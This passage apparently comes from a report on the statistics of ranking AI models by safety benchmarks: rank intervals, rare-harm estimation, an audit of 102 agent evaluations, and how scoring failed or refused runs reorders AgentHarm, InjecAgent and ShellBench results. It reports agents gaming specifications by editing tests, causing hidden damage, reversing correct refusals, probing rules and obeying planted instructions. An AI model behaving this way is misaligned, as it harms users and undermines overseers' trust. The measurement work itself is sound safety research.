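### The uncertainty of a rank

Ranking many systems requires many comparisons. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds a confidence interval for each system's rank by testing every pair. The best rank in the interval is one more than the number of systems the tests show to be better, and the worst is the total number of systems minus the number shown to be worse. If the tests show that two of 18 systems are safer than a given one and five are more harmful, its interval is 3 to 13.

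*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines such intervals for one system's rank and for all the ranks at once. With 18 systems, the evaluator has to allow for 17 comparisons to rank one system and 153 to rank them all. Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 takes about 59,000 runs per system with a simple correction for 153 tests, compared with 23,500 without the correction.

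Neuhof and Benjamini also show that the uncertainty in a ranking depends on what counts as an independent observation. They used the answers of 15 models to a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, the intervals separated the models clearly. When they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each prompt wording as one observation separated the models again, even with only 57 wordings, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between subjects.

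In agent evaluations, tasks correspond to the subjects in a study. An evaluator who wants the ranking to hold on new tasks has to sample more tasks, because repeating the same ones makes the result more precise only for those tasks. Even when a system's average performance is known very precisely, its rank can still vary from task to task. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) separates the uncertainty about average performance, which shrinks with more data, from the spread of a model's ranks across tasks, which may not shrink.

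A test may be unable to rank models even when the harmful behaviour is common. *BEAVER* (2025) used 300 prompts per task to estimate how often five models were likely to reveal email addresses from a leaked data set. For each model, at least 42% of the prompts carried more than a 10% chance of a leak. But the five confidence intervals overlapped, so 300 prompts were not enough to show that any model leaked less than another.

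### Estimating harm that is too rare to count

Several recent methods try to measure rare harm in language models without waiting for it to happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models up to 10,000 times each, and the ranking of two models reversed as the number of samples grew. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, the shares were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

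To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by

P(answer | original model) / P(answer | altered model).

In importance sampling, a harmful answer with a probability of 10% under the altered model and 0.01% under the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can.

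The experiments covered single answers, not agents. For conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user and multiplying the weights across turns, but small differences compound over many steps. If each step's text were 10% more likely under the altered model, a 100-step run would have a weight of about 1/14,000. An estimate for long runs could then depend on a few runs with unusually large weights.

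Another way to search is to split a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a 10% chance of leading to the next, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance, and an evaluator can estimate each stage's probability from a moderate sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to the internal activations of small models to estimate the chance that a particular word or word fragment comes next. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Older methods that search through possible inputs often found no example and gave an estimate of zero.

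Parulekar and Liu's method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the model's activations well. It often beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the alternative could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tended to overestimate. Overestimates don't change a ranking if they inflate every system's rate by the same factor, but they can reverse the order if they affect only some systems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics.

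Extrapolation doesn't require altering the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

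An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry about a release, but far too coarse to separate A from B. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, an assumption that adversaries who adapt to the model would violate. In Angell and colleagues' study, just rewording one request without changing its meaning raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

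Certification is meant to give limits on the probability of harm that are certain or hold with a stated confidence. Nazeri and colleagues explore the tree of possible answers to one prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful branches they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm if the classifier labels harm correctly and no later text can make a harmful answer harmless. But the search may miss harmful branches, so a low total can't show that a model is safe. To rank one system as more harmful than another, an evaluator needs a lower limit for the first that exceeds an upper limit for the second.

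*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) provides upper limits on the probability of specified forbidden answers, whatever the input. By its calculation, a system that handles ten requests per second and is allowed about one such answer a year needs a limit of around one in a billion. The guarantee applies to a finite list of answers, so it doesn't cover harm that nobody has listed.

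*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies the risk of a catastrophic answer across whole conversations drawn at random from a network of related questions. Its lower limits on that risk reached 70% for the worst model. *Lumos* (2025) shows that such certificates use the Clopper–Pearson interval for independent samples, so the limits hold only for the chosen distribution of conversations.

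Angell et al., Jones et al. and Nazeri et al. all record only whether an output is harmful, with no separate category for competing events. They count a refusal as harmless, and Nazeri et al. do the same for an answer that ends early without harm. If these methods were extended to agents in the same way, they would estimate cumulative incidence, not net risk.

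## What do current AI evaluations record, and what can their rankings support?

Many evaluations of AI agents also record harm without recording how the harmless runs ended. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 and noted which endings each one distinguishes. Of these, 87 record harm in some form and 26 record safe stopping as a separate outcome, but only 20 do both. None releases everything needed to estimate the rate of every competing ending at each step.

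### An audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of AI developers and safety institutes, then followed citations in both directions. The search stopped when two rounds of queries in a row found nothing new. An evaluation qualified if it let an agent act over more than one step and measured unauthorized actions, stopping on impossible tasks, shortcuts that break the specification, running out of budget, or persistence.

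| What the evaluation provides | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as an outcome | 87 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Safe stopping as its own outcome | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Blocked attempts separate from successful ones | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |
| Running out of budget separate from failure | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Step-by-step logs | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

"Harm" in the first row covers both effects outside the agent's permitted limits and passing a test by violating the specification, so an agent that deletes a stranger's files and one that edits a unit test both count. The 79 evaluations counted as merging an exhausted budget with failure include some that don't mention the distinction, because Bouke coded those as "no".

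This merging matters for some rankings and not others. Suppose an evaluator publishes only that 2.0% of system A's runs and 6.3% of system B's ended in harm within 100 steps, and that all the rest failed. These figures are enough to rank the two systems by cumulative incidence but not by harm per step, because the failed runs could have broken down at step 1 or continued to step 100. A's rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2.0% per step, and B's from 0.06% to 6.3%.

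Of the 26 evaluations that release at least some step-by-step logs, 11 provide enough data to estimate the per-step harm rate, though some of the logs must be relabelled first. Three provide enough to estimate the rate of safe stopping. The 840-run experiment in which the test software blocked every prohibited tool comes closest to meeting all of Bouke's conditions. It releases all its runs, separates runs that exhausted their budget from failures, and logs blocked calls, but it has no outcome code for a safe stop.

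That experiment compared low and maximal reasoning effort. The agents probed the rules more often at maximal effort, but the two settings tied on harm because no harm was possible. In OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, the share of agents using the improvised message board rose from about zero at the three lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. Bouke suggests that the results are compatible because one environment blocked forbidden actions and the other let some through. The two studies are very different, and nobody has tested this interpretation by running the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

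Evaluations that carefully measure whether a model stops often don't record harm. FeasiGen, one of the benchmarks in the audit, removes a tool that the task requires. Nine models carried on anyway in 23.5% to 73.9% of 1,036 such tasks. These rates rank the models by how often they fail to stop, but don't distinguish between harmlessly wasting the budget and trying something forbidden.

Another benchmark, HopRefusalBench, gives agents eight search calls and records running out of them as a separate ending. In its tests, further searching led agents to reverse between 20.4% and 67.3% of refusals that were correct at first. An evaluator who ended each run at the first refusal would therefore credit some models with refusals they would soon have reversed.

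### How far to trust the counts

A second coder, who hadn't seen the first coder's answers, repeated the work on 30 evaluations. The two agreed 90% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded harm, and 87% of the time on whether it recorded safe stopping in any form. They agreed 73% to 77% of the time on whether it separated blocked attempts, separated exhausted budgets or released its logs, but only half the time on what it counted as one step. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.31 to 0.73 on the yes-or-no questions.

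A third pass settled 550 answers for 50 evaluations by checking the original sources, and 108 of them (about 20%) differed from the first coder's. The other 52 evaluations have only one coder's answers. These may be wrong at the same rate, but the 50 evaluations were not a random sample, so the rate could differ.

Bouke also repeated the count with every partial or unclear answer treated as "yes", and again with each treated as "no". Treating them as "yes" raises the number of evaluations with both outcomes from 20 to 27, which is still only about a quarter.

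The corpus is a larger limitation. One author built the statistical model, wrote audit questions that favour what the model needs, and chose the evaluations. Bouke read 67 of the 102 evaluations in full, 29 in part or through another source, and 6 only as abstracts. The audit is good evidence that few evaluations record harm and safe stopping together, but 79 out of 102 is not an estimate of how common merged endings are across the field.

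### What an evaluator should write down

Bouke proposes a record with one row for every step of every run.

| Entry | What a ranking needs it for |
|---|---|
| Run, task, model and agent software, and any group of runs that share a task or environment | Comparing systems on the same tasks and allowing for related runs |
| Whether the task is possible within the permitted limits | Keeping impossible tasks apart from the rest |
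| The budget, and whether the agent knows it | Judging whether the results apply to other budgets |
| Step number, in a fixed unit | Calculating rates per step |
| Event: completion, safe stop, harm, blocked attempt, halt by a monitor, another ending, or none | Counting harm and its competing events |
| Whether a forbidden attempt took effect | Separating the agent's attempts from their success |
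| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software obeyed | Finding safe stops that the software ignored |
| Whether a monitor was absent, watching or halting | Separating detection from intervention |
| What followed any harm | Studying detection and recovery |
| How the run ended, or that its budget cut it off | Identifying censored runs |
| Location of the raw log | Checking the other entries |

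This record has no separate code for breakdowns, so they would be recorded as "another ending". An evaluator comparing A and B would have to add a code for them, because 98% of A's runs end in a breakdown.

Developers who can't release full logs could publish counts of each event at each step, which Bouke accepts as a minimum. For A, the first line would show 1,000 runs under way, 2 harmful events and 98 breakdowns, and the next would start with 900 runs. Readers could then calculate the per-step harm rate, the cumulative incidence at any horizon, and how A and B rank under the never-harmed and still-running rules. They could not calculate the net risk, even from the full record. So far Bouke has only checked that the estimation software works, using a small local model.

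### Survival studies of language models

A few researchers already use survival analysis, which doctors use to study survival times, to follow language models step by step. Li, Krishnan and Padman's study of repeated questioning covered 36,951 turns. It followed each conversation to the first wrong answer and censored those that got through every follow-up without one. Its concordance values of 0.845 to 0.874 are for ranking conversations, not language models.

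A separate comparison could rank the nine language models by the share of conversations in which each gave a wrong answer by the eighth follow-up. If a model sometimes stopped answering, that would be a competing event.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung's study of first reward claims covered 84,540 trajectories in which agents could claim a reward early or wait for a better one. Its Kaplan–Meier curves and step-by-step regressions describe when agents claim early, which is a different task from grading a risk score with a concordance index. Bouke notes that the study models only one kind of ending. This is enough if only a claim can end a trajectory before censoring at step 20. If some agents crashed and the analyst censored them, the curves would show the net risk of a claim, assuming crashes and claims are independent, instead of its cumulative incidence.

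The time until a jailbreak can be analysed in the same way. A jailbreak occurs when a user gets a chatbot to give a harmful answer that it should refuse. The event would be the first such answer, and a conversation that reached the turn limit without one would be censored. But the chatbot may also end the conversation, which is a competing event. An attacker may give up after several firm refusals, and treating that as independent censoring would be risky because the refusals are probably related to how the conversation would have continued.

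Suppose two chatbots each have a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the second also ends the conversation at 10% of turns. Over 20 turns, the first gives a harmful answer in 33% of conversations and the second in 15%. If the analyst censors the conversations that the chatbot ended, both appear to have a risk of 33%. For the second chatbot, that figure overstates the risk for a user who leaves when the chatbot does, but it is correct for an attacker who opens a new conversation each time and keeps going for 20 turns in total.

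### When failing to do harm counts as safe

Most safety benchmarks publish one figure per model, and that figure depends on how they score failed runs. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues examined this for AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. A grader checks how many of a task's criteria the agent met, and the safety score is one minus the average share met. The score doesn't count refusals separately, so an agent that attempts a fraud and gets stuck at the start scores the same as one that refuses.

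Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed all three of the study's main benchmarks. The table compares it with five others and includes accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The InjecAgent column shows resistance to planted instructions.

| Model | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
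| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 30.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 | 0.77 | 33.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 50.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.35 | 0.34 | 28.0% |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 44.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B's safety score can't show whether the model is too weak to do harm, although the scoring rule allows a model to score well for that reason. Capability alone doesn't determine the safety score. Mistral Nemo did even worse on GPQA and has one of the lower safety scores, while o3-mini did best on GPQA and has one of the higher ones.

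If incapacity explained most of the differences in safety scores, models that are bad at ordinary tasks should look safer. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation in that direction (−0.23) between AgentHarm safety and success at customer-service tasks. The 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.23, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

AgentHarm safety correlated more clearly, at 0.72, with resistance to jailbreak prompts in ordinary chat. Ordinary chat requires no tools, so the correlation suggests that the AgentHarm score reflects more than poor tool use. But it doesn't explain any single model's score. To find out why Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89, an evaluator would have to count its refusals and failed attempts separately.

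The difference between refusing a harmful task and failing at it would matter to a developer. Suppose one agent refuses 89 of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 11, while a second agent attempts them all and meets 11% of the criteria on each. Both score 0.89. If better tools let the second agent meet 60% of the criteria, its score falls to 0.40, while the first agent's stays the same. AgentHarm's score follows the cumulative incidence of harm, with partial credit for unfinished harm, so it suits someone who will use the agent as it is. It doesn't estimate the risk once the agent can complete the tasks it now fails.

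InjecAgent's score excludes invalid outputs, so a model doesn't appear safer just because it failed to produce valid ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest valid outputs, 116 of 300, while all 300 of o3-mini's were valid. Models with more general knowledge tended to produce more valid outputs, so the exclusion affects some models more than others.

How an evaluation treats invalid outputs can reverse a ranking. Attacks succeeded in 79 of the 300 tests on Llama-3.1-8B and 86 of the 300 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Llama was slightly safer over the whole set. But Gemini produced 297 valid outputs and Llama far fewer. Among valid outputs alone, attacks succeeded 68% of the time on Llama and 29% on Gemini.

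The 26% and 29% rates over all 300 tests are cumulative incidences. The rates among valid outputs estimate net risk, the chance of a successful attack if every output were usable. An unusable output ends the test before the attack can succeed, so excluding it doesn't distort the comparison the way deleting A's crashed runs did. The net risk estimates still assume that attacks would have worked as often on the unusable outputs as on the valid ones.

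Without that assumption, Llama-3.1-8B's net risk could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Only 9 of the other 21 models tested on InjecAgent are certain to be more robust than Llama-3.1-8B on these 300 tests, even before allowing for sampling error.

AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful requests, while InjecAgent tests whether it obeys planted instructions. A model may be good at resisting one and bad at resisting the other, which could explain Llama's contrasting positions on the two benchmarks. Their treatment of incapacity isn't the main reason, because Llama ranks 20th of 22 models on InjecAgent when only valid outputs count, and would still rank only 16th if every invalid output counted as safe.

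### Failed runs in three newer benchmarks

An agent can also do what the user asked and cause damage along the way. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 shell-scripting tasks. In one, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can safely run twice, and the agent meets that requirement by emptying the source file. After each attempt at a task, one hidden test checks whether the task succeeded and another checks for a specific kind of harm.

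| Agent | Task success | Harm in all runs | Harm together with success | Harm among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 73.3% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 53.3% | 50.7% | 53.1% |

The share of all runs with harm is the cumulative incidence of harm. The share of all runs with both harm and success is the cumulative incidence of a narrower event, and an agent can lower it by failing more tasks. The share of successful runs with harm leaves out the failures. It doesn't track cumulative incidence or net risk, but a user can learn from it how often a finished job comes with hidden damage.

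GPT-5.5 Pro looks safer than Claude Opus 5 when ranked by the share of all runs that both succeed and cause harm, but more harmful when ranked by the share of successful runs that cause harm. It failed more tasks, which lowers the first percentage but also shrinks the denominator of the second. Both gaps are 2.5 points, and each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the reversal illustrates how the counting rule can change a ranking but is poor evidence about the two agents.

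The two agents' order on harm in all runs is even less certain. Their percentages fit totals of 146 runs for Claude Opus 5 and 149 for GPT-5.5 Pro better than 150 for each, so a few runs seem to be missing. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the harm rate over all 150 tasks could be 56.7% to 59.3% for Claude and 57.3% to 58.0% for GPT.

These rates also don't describe everyday use. Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks until weaker agents caused harm while completing them, then kept the 150 best-rated examples. Human reviewers judged 21 of a sample of 25 to be valid tests. Selecting tasks this way makes harm common enough to compare agents with few runs, but the agents might rank differently on ordinary tasks, where such harm is presumably much rarer.

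*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of situations, with 570 cases in simulated tool environments. Some users are honest but vague, and others try to manipulate the agent. A language model judges the whole record of each run, so it can detect an unsafe step that leaves no trace at the end. The main comparison of 13 agents uses a "success-conditioned safe rate", which leaves out failed executions.

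The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a failure. If refusals counted as failures, the rule could lower a cautious agent's rank. An agent that refuses 60 of 100 requests and acts unsafely on 10 of the other 40 has a safe rate of 75% if refusals are excluded and 90% if they are included. An agent that never refuses and acts unsafely 20 times has a safe rate of 80%, so it ranks above the cautious agent only when refusals are excluded. A rate based only on successful executions is a conditional risk, and it equals the net risk only if the failed executions would have been unsafe just as often.

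*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) treats some failures in the opposite way from AgentHarm. It ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, for a total of 53,100 runs. Each model used several harnesses, the software that lets it read files and use tools. A run that left no files failed every criterion, including the safety criteria, so an agent that produced nothing counted as unsafe.

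| Model | Safety failures, all runs | Runs that left files | Runs that met every correctness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 14.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 20.6% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 20.1% | 7.9% |

The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra is 11.1 points over all runs (95% interval 6.4 to 16.1) and 6.8 points among runs that left files (2.1 to 11.9). Gemini left no files in about 13% of its runs in each of two harnesses, and in very few runs in the other harnesses. If we count the runs without files as harmless, the gap is just under 6 points. Astra ranks as safer under all three ways of counting, so this comparison is fairly robust.

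Other models' ranks depend on which runs are counted. Muse Wonder Full moves from sixth safest of the 12 models to third when the empty runs are left out, overtaking Muse Wonder 1.0. GPT-6 Luna ties with Gemini over all runs but looks much safer when only correct runs are counted. But Luna passed only 19% of its attempts, so its correct runs may come mostly from easy tasks, where there was less to get wrong.

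The figure for all runs therefore reflects the combined risk of unsafe behaviour and breakdown, while the other two are conditional on an outcome that differs between models. None of the three is exactly a rate of harm, because some safety criteria also require a complete answer. In the part chosen for public release, the most commonly failed safety criterion requires a plan to collect a child from school, and an answer that doesn't mention the child fails it. For 170 of 362 safety criteria, the only runs that failed were those that left no files. To measure the cumulative incidence of harm, an evaluator would have to separate harmful actions from missing work.

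### Rankings that disagree

How benchmarks treat failed runs is only one reason their rankings of models differ. R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, ranks models as monitors by asking them to label stored agent logs as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision and recall. A monitor that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of 21 real models, but its AUC would be 0.5.

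Wang and colleagues resampled the test items to check whether R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank the models differently because of chance in the choice of items. Each benchmark's ranking hardly changed, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the differences. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, and resampling the items doesn't show how much the scores would change on a second run.

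The choice of models matters more. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety (refusing harmful tasks) and the ability to recognize harmless logs on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm and InjecAgent. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. Twelve models are too few to prove that the rankings have nothing in common, and benchmarks that test different behaviours needn't agree. But a developer would have little reason to expect the top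 model on one of these benchmarks to come top on the others.
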